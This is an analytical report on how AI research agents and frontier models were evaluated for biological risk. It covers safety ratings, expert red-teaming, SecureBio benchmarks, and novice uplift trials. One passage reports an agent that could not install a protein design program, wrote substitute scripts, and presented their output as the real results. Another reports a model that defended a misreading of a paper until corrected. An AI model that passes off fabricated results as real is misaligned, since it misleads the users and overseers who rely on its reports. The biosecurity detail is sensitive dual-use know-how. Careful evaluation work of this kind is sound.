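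| OpenAI, gpt-oss open-weight models (August 2025) | Model card with the release, below High even after hostile retraining | Yes, for the retrained biology version |
| Google, Deep Research (December 2024) | No rating for the tool, and a late report for the model it used from April 2025 | Nothing published for the tool |
| Anthropic, Research (April 2025) | No rating for the feature, but a system card for the leading model | Nothing published for the feature |
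| xAI, DeepSearch (February 2025) | None with the launch | No tests published |
| Perplexity, Deep Research (February 2025) | None with the launch | No tests published |
| Search-o1 and DeepResearcher, open research systems (2025) | None, only tests of how well they answer questions | No tests published |

By April 2025, five companies were selling or giving away much the same service, but only one had published tests of what its finished research agent could do in biology. The other four may have run tests without publishing them, and the lack of published results does not show that their agents were dangerous. Some were also weaker than OpenAI's. When an agent can run on models from other companies, as Perplexity's can, it is unclear who should test the combination. The model's developer may never see the search system, and the company that adds the search may have no biologists.

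The rules OpenAI adopted in April 2025 require an assessment of any agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, and of important new features that make an earlier assessment out of date. If the whole industry adopted such a rule, it would cover a powerful new search tool even when the model behind it is old.

### Ratings at the end of 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI normally rated its new models High for biology. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, gave that rating to all three models in the family, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol, launched on 17 November, are both rated High for biology and chemistry. Because even OpenAI's cheapest model can reach the threshold, a High rating can still trigger safeguards but no longer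 distinguishes the most dangerous models from the rest.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found Astra highly capable in biology, but with mixed changes from earlier models, so its rating does not reflect a sudden advance. Under the 2025 definition, a model reaches the next threshold, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the full engineering work without human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological abilities.

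The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI closed its preparedness team at the end of July 2026. Senior staff in other teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Specialists may now be closer to the decisions in their own fields, but no single team assesses all the risks together.

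The newer tests have moved away from textbook knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so a model should not be able to find the answers by searching. Another exploratory test measures how well a model invents new methods in computational biology, and a third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms it can complete alone. In early 2025 OpenAI was mainly testing whether its models could help people reproduce published science, whereas these tests measure whether a model can contribute something that is not in the literature.

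## What did outside experts find when they tested them?

Outside experts found that the agents were better than earlier models at connecting work from different sources and at leading specialists to obscure papers. They saw little sign that the agents could turn that material into workable new threats, and they warned of errors that could waste months of a user's time. Most of this evidence comes from small groups who questioned the agents by hand for a few hours or days, using versions that OpenAI supplied.

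### Could the agents come up with something new?

For the February 2025 system card, biosecurity experts at Signature Science, which does national security work in the life sciences, tested whether the helpful-only version of deep research could come up with new biological threats. OpenAI reports on 31 of their scenarios. The test went beyond compiling, because no paper contained the answer. Still, an agent that reads widely might find connections between separate literatures, as Swanson did with fish oil.

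The experts found deep research meaningfully better than o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They thought o1 was good at collecting relevant knowledge, while deep research could also connect scattered sources and apply the ideas in a new way. But OpenAI reports that none of the 31 scenarios reached the High or Critical level, and that deep research never gave an answer the experts considered both new and technically feasible.

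Either condition is much easier to meet alone. A model can propose something new that would never work, or something workable that is already in print. OpenAI did not report how many answers met only one condition, or how experts without AI would have done on the same scenarios, so readers can't tell how close the model came. The number of scenarios also limits the result. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of them, the chance of seeing no success in 31 is

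(1 − *p*)³¹.

This is about 5% when *p* is 0.09, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. A user could ask hundreds of times, but would then have to recognise the one good answer among the bad ones.

Signature Science repeated the exercise on ChatGPT agent in July, this time with chemistry experts as well. According to OpenAI's summary, the experts found that the agent could effectively synthesise published literature on new and modified threats, but that it gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing a threat that was new, feasible and dangerous.

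The July result supports the February one but is slightly weaker. In February the experts placed no scenario at High or Critical, while in July OpenAI reported only that none was Critical. Between the two tests, the company removed new kinds of threat from its definition of High, so a result that would have counted as High in February had no level of its own in July. OpenAI also did not say how many scenarios the second test included.

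A test from November 2026 suggests that the weakness has lasted. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of the test, in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous ideas out of a helpful-only GPT-6.2 Astra. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. However, they used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge, and an expert who guided the model step by step might have got further. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas, so outsiders have only the experts' brief conclusion.

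### SecureBio's test of ChatGPT agent

SecureBio looked more directly at what searching added. Eight members of its AI group manually questioned a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent through ChatGPT. They focused on tasks where top human performers had beaten earlier models, or that depended mainly on finding information online.

They took questions from four of SecureBio's own tests and compared the agent with o3. They called a question hard if o3 had answered it correctly at most three times in ten attempts, and used questions that o3 always got right as controls. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly.

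| Test | Subject | Questions given to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 15 hard, 10 control | Same as o3: right on the control questions, wrong on the hard ones |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with high-risk human pathogens | 5 hard, 5 control | Below o3, after the agent's behaviour changed |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory methods | 5 hard, 5 control | Below o3, after the agent's behaviour changed |
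| World-Class Biology | Knowledge that very few specialists have | 10 that depended mainly on literature search | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

The two middle results provide very little information about the agent. During SecureBio's testing, the agent apparently stopped working through long chains of searching, reasoning and running code and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. The testers were using an online service that could change without any action on their part, a common problem for outside evaluators.

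The ten World-Class Biology questions are the most relevant to literature compiling. SecureBio chose questions whose answers were either in a single publication or had to be assembled from a specific set of them. Suppose the boatbuilder asks how one alloy behaves in brackish water, and the only measurements are in a harbour authority's report from the 1970s. The agent has to find that report, because neither general knowledge of metals nor a popular review article will supply the figure.

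SecureBio concluded that the agent was better than o3 on tasks that benefited from retrieving and analysing many sources, and roughly as good on other tasks. The testers considered some of the resulting abilities qualitatively new and particularly useful to a malicious user. They also found the agent more accurate than o3 at working out which harmful options would be the most practical, a judgment a novice would otherwise have to get from an expert.

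Three further tasks required the agent to use tools on a computer. It did almost perfectly on a DNA design task that involved writing code. It partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, where it avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. In the third, it could not install a specialised protein design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real program's results. The same thing had happened with o3. The false results were harder to detect than an invented figure in a report because they came from code that had run.

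### How much can ten questions show?

Four correct answers against 1.5 sounds like a large improvement, but ten questions are very few. One way to check the result is to ask how often a model no better than o3 would do as well by luck. An average of 1.5 out of 10 is a success rate of 15%. If each question has that chance of a correct answer, the probability of four or more is

*P*(*X* ≥ 4) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀³ C(10, *k*) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.05.

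Here *X* is the number of correct answers and C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from ten. A model with o3's ability would therefore get four or more right about once in 20 attempts at the test. The chance would be slightly lower if o3 found some of the ten questions easier than others.

The result is less impressive because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually failed, and o3 may have been unlucky on some of them. If the true rate were 20% instead of 15%, the chance of four or more correct answers would rise to 12%. Picking questions by one model's failures also favours any model with different strengths. Suppose one student knows half the answers to a quiz and another knows the other half. The second would score 100% on the questions the first failed, even though they are equally good.

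The virology questions somewhat weaken this objection. SecureBio picked the 15 hard ones in a similar way, based on o3's failures, so luck and different strengths should have helped the agent there too, but it still failed them. The agent improved on questions that needed a literature search but not on questions about practical laboratory problems, and this pattern is better evidence than the four correct answers alone.

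The test makes it fairly likely that ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at finding scattered answers, but it can't show whether the agent was slightly better or several times as good. The agent answered four of the ten questions correctly, so the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%. Search may not explain all of the improvement, because the agent ran on a newer model than o3 as well as having more tools.

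### What specialists noticed when they used the agent

Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience on dangerous human viruses, spent about ten hours questioning the agent freely. They found that it gave accurate citations and web addresses more often than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. They could also ask for background knowledge, an experimental design, protocols and practical advice in a single request.

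Accurate citations help an expert even when the report is unreliable. A virologist can read the cited paper and ignore the agent's summary, while a novice depends much more on the summary.

OpenAI separately invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to try potentially dangerous tasks with a helpful-only version of its agent for three to five hours each. In a survey afterward, they rated its success at 7.7 out of 10 on average. They put it close to the level of a subject expert at finding information, explaining it and troubleshooting. It did worse when it had to act, for example by operating design software, partly because of incomplete answers and technical faults.

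The seven experts saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and for researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgment. Scattered literature was probably the largest remaining obstacle for these people. The experts thought the agent could compile what is known about methods and equipment in minutes rather than days. They expected someone like an undergraduate biologist to still lack the practical skill and critical judgment to use the result, but they also wrote that the real threat comes from a resourceful, persistent novice.

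They gave a concrete reason for thinking that a novice would struggle. The agent still supplied incorrect details, and they estimated that these could set back a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. A simple calculation shows how errors of this kind can cancel out the time an agent saves. Let *t* be the time saved by a report, *c* the time lost to a serious error, and *q* the chance that the user acts on one. The expected saving is

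*t* − *q* × *c*.

If a report saves five days and an error wastes 90, the user loses time on average once *q*, the chance of an error, is above about 5.6%. These numbers are only illustrative, and a patient person may not mind losing three months.

The experts' estimates are also opinions. OpenAI did not report timing anyone on the same task with and without the agent. The estimated time saving is believable because ChatGPT's deep research finished the dental implant search quickly, though that search was far from complete. The estimate of months lost to errors is harder to check because nobody in the review carried out the work.

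In February, another group of experts had considered the risk from novices. They saw OpenAI's test results for deep research and had limited use of the model, with and without its safety training. They judged that it would not "fully" enable the average novice to create a biological threat. This is only modest reassurance, because a tool can help someone considerably without fully enabling them, and the seven experts in July were not worried about the average novice.

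Gathering scattered information can also be dangerous when the information isn't scientific. One of OpenAI's outside testers used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. Once the agent has found the pages, this takes no scientific skill, and neither does compiling details about a private person.

### World-Class Biology after 2025

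SecureBio then ran the full World-Class Biology test on each new flagship model from OpenAI. The test has 96 questions on subjects such as experimental design and rare biological mechanisms. The models answer in their own words, and a rubric lists what a good answer must and must not contain. In the post *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, executive director Ben Mueller writes that human experts score under 15% on the test, often because success depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to search for.

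The table combines figures from SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5 and from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Who took the test | Score on World-Class Biology |
|---|---|
| Human experts | Under 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |

The scores have not risen steadily. In November 2026 SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on this test than earlier models had, although it improved on two others. Small differences mean little, partly because the scores leave out questions that a model refused. SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5 and described this as the largest improvement from one model to the next. That lead implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, not the 53.2% from April. The April figure came from a pre-release version, so a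 different version or different settings could explain the gap of about six points, which is two-thirds the size of the improvement.

These scores aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT agent's four out of ten, so they don't show that literature compiling improved from 40% to 68%. SecureBio picked those ten questions because published papers contained the answers and o3 usually failed them, and it put them to the agent by hand. The later scores average at least ten attempts at the full test, which is much broader. Mueller's description suggests that searching often can't supply the answers to the full test, so a model could improve greatly on World-Class Biology without getting better at finding obscure papers.

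A 2026 result points the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% both with and without Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. On this test, the model's knowledge and reasoning seem to matter more than the software around it.

The comparison with people is also imperfect, because SecureBio's experts often answered only some of the questions, and the one person who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered just two. Still, the gap between under 15% and more than 50% is too large for this to explain. SecureBio now publishes scores for nine companies' models on a public dashboard, calculated in a standard way, and reports that frontier models have passed its human baselines.

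Donoughe points out that this success makes models harder to test. Experts write the questions and check the answers, so once models know more than the experts, nobody can write a reliable answer key. Testers can instead have a model predict the results of new experiments, then run the experiments to check. But this does not work well for new ideas, insights or judgments, whose value may take years to become clear. It will therefore probably stay difficult to test, as Signature Science tried to, whether a model can turn scattered papers into a workable new idea.

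### Later experts on how models read papers

SecureBio's conversations with newer models are more informative about literature compiling than the test scores are. In April 2026, three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. When given papers that disagreed, the models offered balanced arguments and identified differences between the experimental systems that could explain the conflict. They also used several articles to compile a complex procedure for growing specialised cells from stem cells, and marked where the articles differed or the evidence was uncertain. Unlike o3, they openly admitted when they did not know something.

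This is a clear advance on the research agents of 2025, which often ignored conflicts between sources. But one version also misread a publication and made claims that the cited paper did not support. When the testers asked further questions, it defended the false conclusion and dropped it only after they pointed out the error. Asking again would only have made the wrong answer look more certain to a novice.

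The scientists also gave the newer version a set of samples and a research aim. It proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study. This is consistent with the poor results on new threats, because planning the sensible next step in an established line of research is a different task from inventing something that nobody has considered.

SecureBio similarly thought that GPT-5.5 was probably of limited value to novices because its answers kept to general concepts, but that experienced people could still use it to find research bottlenecks and choose a direction. Its experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave meaningful uplift to experts on dual-use tasks, but that a human still had to make up for the model's limited judgment and perspective.

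A newer test, ReproBAIT, measures whether an agent can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' performance. A helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 78% and 107%, depending on the task, so it sometimes slightly outperformed the published tool. For work done entirely on a computer, it has become much easier to go from reading a method to using it, though laboratory work still requires manual work and equipment.

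It may also need less unwritten knowledge than most scientists believe. Donoughe reports that SecureBio's research found that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with each other, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. If that is right, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than sceptics who rely on it think. But Donoughe gives no figures and says it is an open question how much knowledge truly can't be written down.

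### What governments and a security charity added

Government testers have contributed less to this question. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to prototypes of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's account of their work describes attempts to get past the safeguards using biological queries that OpenAI provided, but does not include a measure of how much the agent's searching helped with a scientific task.

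The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security charity that also works on biological risks, commented on the release but reported no tests of its own. In *Risky Business*, Teran praised OpenAI's precautionary High rating and called the company's approach an example for the industry, but left open whether the protections would work in practice.

Teran also repeated OpenAI's assumption that a successful attacker would need to question the agent for weeks or months. The virologists' experience of stacking tasks gives some reason to doubt this. If one request can cover work that used to take many separate questions, a malicious user may leave fewer traces. The process might still be long, because most of the time could go to laboratory work and failed attempts.

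### Who paid, chose the version and published?

In 2025 OpenAI controlled most of what the public learned from these experts. It engaged Signature Science, invited the seven reviewers, supplied the models and published the results in its own system cards. SecureBio's findings on ChatGPT agent also appeared there. The cards include many unwelcome findings, such as new abilities that could help a malicious user, but readers could not compare OpenAI's summaries with what the experts had written.

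SecureBio has since published its own reports on several models. According to its principles for model assessment, developers sometimes pay the costs of an assessment, and the public report discloses whether they did. Payment never depends on the results. SecureBio chooses the methods and writes the conclusions, and it asks for versions without safety training or filters to measure a model's full ability. Developers see the report before publication and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they may not have results removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio follows a standard for independent evaluation that it helped to write.

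These rules cover direct payment for a result but not other sources of influence. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that the group licenses its tests to several leading AI companies and has received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also supported the development of the Virology Capabilities Test. A group that needs continued access and licence fees has some reason to stay on good terms with developers.

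Its other income may bias it in the opposite direction. Mueller and Donoughe also list a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and contracts with the US government and the EU's AI Office. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $18,550 for the public dashboard as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. Funders and staff who worry about AI may be readier to see danger in an ambiguous result. Nothing in the published record shows that either pressure changed a finding, and the mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra don't strongly favor either side.

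Limited time may be a bigger problem than money. SecureBio had eight days with the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it got access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. The early findings led OpenAI to fix a weakness in how the model refused dangerous requests. SecureBio's own account became public on 2 December, 15 days after the release.

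Even with more time and complete independence, testers would still be uncertain how test results relate to harm. Mueller and Donoughe write that it is still an open question how scores on tests like theirs translate into real-world risk, and they made answering it a priority for 2026. The experts judged the agents' written answers, and most could tell a good answer from a bad one.

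## Does a compiled report let an untrained person do more?

In 2025, untrained people using AI answered difficult biology questions correctly about three times as often as people who had only the internet. AI helped untrained people far less in the laboratory. The largest trial found no significant difference in how many people completed its main tasks with and without AI, and a later analysis traced part of the failure to wrong advice from the AI models.

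These trials measure uplift by comparing people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. Both groups can find the same published papers, so any difference comes from what AI adds. But none of the main trials tested a deep research agent alone. The AI groups also used ordinary chatbots, so the results are better evidence about AI help in general than about compiled reports.

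### The early trials

Two trials from 2024, before companies sold deep research agents, found little benefit. In one, RAND, an American research institute, asked teams to plan a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. There were 12 teams working for 80 hours each, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in workability between the two groups' plans.

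OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks on the same subject, and let half of each group use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

By 2025 the results had begun to change. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The models provided notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But such trials were small, with perhaps eight to ten participants, and each usually tested only one company's model.

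### Up to 13 hours with several models

Zhang and colleagues wanted a larger trial in which people could compare answers from several models, as a real user might. They came closest to testing compiled reports, because their AI group could use Google's Deep Research.

The study included 57 novices, defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds outside science, in subjects such as English, film and psychology. These ten answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with AI for one question and without it for the next. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long computer-based task and was randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

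The questions came from eight sets of tests, including SecureBio's virology and World-Class Biology tests. Participants had an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question, six hours for a World-Class Biology question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI could choose among models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and could request one Deep Research report an hour.

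AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if *p*₀ is the accuracy without AI and *p*₁ the accuracy with it, the odds ratio is

[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] = 4.16.

If *p*₀ is 5%, *p*₁ is about 18%, which is close to the adjusted figures that Zhang and colleagues report, from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate with AI, slightly less than the headline number suggests, and still got most of the questions wrong.

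On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, AI raised the novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts still did better on general laboratory methods, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

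### Why novices did worse than the models

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In general laboratory methods, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of the novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%.

Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. A few participants had found some of the questions online, which makes this result less convincing.

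People who see good advice can still reject it. About 83% of the novices with AI tried to verify the models' answers, and about half said they were unsure which model to believe. One participant got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini on a practical point and had to research it separately. Checking answers is sensible, but it takes knowledge to do well. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

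Novices were also overconfident in their answers. When they reported complete confidence, participants with AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those without AI about 35% of the time. AI improved participants' accuracy more than their ability to recognise their mistakes.

### When participants already had the key paper

Participants used Deep Research in 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI, but Zhang and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for those tasks. A comparison with the other AI tasks would also be hard to interpret, because participants chose when to request a report and may have done so mainly for the hardest questions.

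The longest task, a design problem in virology, provides indirect evidence about the value of compiling. The organisers gave every participant the published paper that contained the central method. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. This was the only one of the eight test sets on which AI gave no advantage.

Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. One participant without AI wrote that they hardly missed it because the task did not require finding and summarising information. If this explanation is right, much of AI's advantage on other tasks may have come from helping novices find the right knowledge, which is what a research agent does.

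The evidence for this is weak because only about 15 people did the task and the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions. The task also differed from the others in length and format, so the paper may not have caused the result.

The participants' notes suggest that AI did more than find sources. An AI-assisted analysis of the notes found that people using AI corrected major errors about 37 percentage points more often, though the interval runs from 6 to 67. Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help (35%), ahead of finding information (25%). One participant without AI complained that the available sources were far too complex to understand, so a collection of relevant papers would have been little use to that person without an explanation.

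### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A person who has a correct answer on a screen may still fail to get a result in the lab. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested how much AI helps novices with lab work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups, 77 with AI and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

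The novices in this trial had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers used harmless, unconnected materials, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

The participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out a method and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the trial. The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

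| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with AI | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 of 76 | 63 of 77 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 of 76 | 12 of 77 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 of 76 | 14 of 77 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 of 76 | 8 of 77 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
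| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Hong and colleagues chose the last row, completion of all three core tasks, as their main result in advance. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed all three, so AI produced no measurable improvement.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that a result will look significant by chance.

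### How much could the trial have missed?

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them. At the much lower actual rates, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

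Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). AI might therefore make people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely, but an effect as large as the one in the desk trial is unlikely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main result.

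The pattern within each task also suggests a modest benefit. Hong's team broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

Most of the biologists and skilled forecasters who made predictions had expected the AI group to do better than it did. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result, according to a trial team member's account published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Before the trial, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The AI group could use o3 throughout the trial, but this did not produce the expected benefit.

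Some of the gap may come from how people used the models. They sent an average of 23 requests a day, but about 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work, even though a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. By the end, people with AI thought it was less useful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

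It is unclear whether the trial overestimates or underestimates the effect of AI in the real world. A trial like this measures the model and the user together, as METR points out, and a user with months of practice might get more out of the same model. Four new leading models also came out while the trial was running. On the other hand, the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some of the work. Someone outside the trial would have to obtain the laboratory and materials themselves and do the work without those simplifications.

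### The wrong pieces of DNA

The AI group did worse only on the DNA task. People first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and decide how to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. They then had to carry out the work by hand.

In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 produced the correct DNA. These results initially suggested that most people solved the puzzle and then failed at the lab work, so it was reasonable to conclude that practical skill was the main obstacle.

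Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that changes this account. The researchers read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 participants used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

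A short formula shows what the new count changes. Let *w* be the share of people with a workable plan and *h* the share of those people who then succeeded by hand. Overall success is *w* × *h*:

- **Original count:** 56/60 × 12/56 = 0.93 × 0.21 = 0.20
- **New count:** 29/60 × 12/29 = 0.48 × 0.41 = 0.20

Overall success is the same, but planning now accounts for much more of the failure. The success rate at the hands-on stage may be as high as 41%, instead of 21%. If better advice had given all 56 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, 23 people would have produced the correct DNA instead of 12.

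That estimate is optimistic, because the 29 people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful or more capable at the bench than the rest. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know how many of the others would have failed anyway. With only 29 people, the 41% also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 26% to 59%. These counts cover only the AI group, so they help explain why its members failed but don't show how they would have done on their own.

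Wrong advice from the models was a large part of the problem. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but were no quicker to submit correct ones. A flawed report would likely affect a novice in the same way.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and cope better with badly worded requests. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible for the planning stage, but only a trial with people can show how much of the improvement would carry over to laboratory work.

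### Was tacit knowledge the obstacle?

Before the reanalysis, some people thought the trial confirmed that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The new count favours the second explanation for the DNA task, since people who chose the wrong pieces lacked information that a better model could provide. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so practical difficulty or lack of time must have mattered too.

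Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* presents the case for a lasting barrier. Biologists learn their craft much as plumbers and surgeons do, by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under their guidance. Written instructions also come from a particular laboratory, so someone working elsewhere has to adapt them to different equipment and supplies. The popularity of YouTube in the trial fits this view, because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to put into words.

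In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Their estimates draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio.

| Skill | Time needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
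| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but they argue that the simplest routes to harm need only basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. But these students usually have teachers and equipment, so their success is weaker evidence of what someone could do alone.

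The laboratory trial gives each side some support. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it within eight weeks, without a teacher. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that such skills require a mentor. But only 12% of the same group produced the harmless virus, and fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks in that time.

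Tests of tacit knowledge don't settle the argument. *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, a summary of an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, reports that the best models scored about 45% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 22% for experts in their own specialties and about 40% for teams of experts. Evidently, much of the advice that experts carry in their heads can be written down, since the models learned it. But the test questions came from experts who described each problem precisely. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details to mention, or may describe the wrong problem.

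On balance, a lack of tacit knowledge explains less of the novices' failure than it first seemed to, at least for the DNA task. The need for tacit knowledge still hinders projects that combine many techniques or go wrong in unfamiliar ways. As models improve, missing unwritten advice will probably become less of a barrier. Manual skill depends more on practice, though AI may reduce the number of attempts a person needs.

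### Who gains the most?

Complete beginners gained a lot when answering questions, because they knew almost nothing at the start. They gained much less from the same kind of help in the laboratory, where they had to notice wrong advice and then do the work. Experts can catch bad advice, but a compiled report mainly saves them time.

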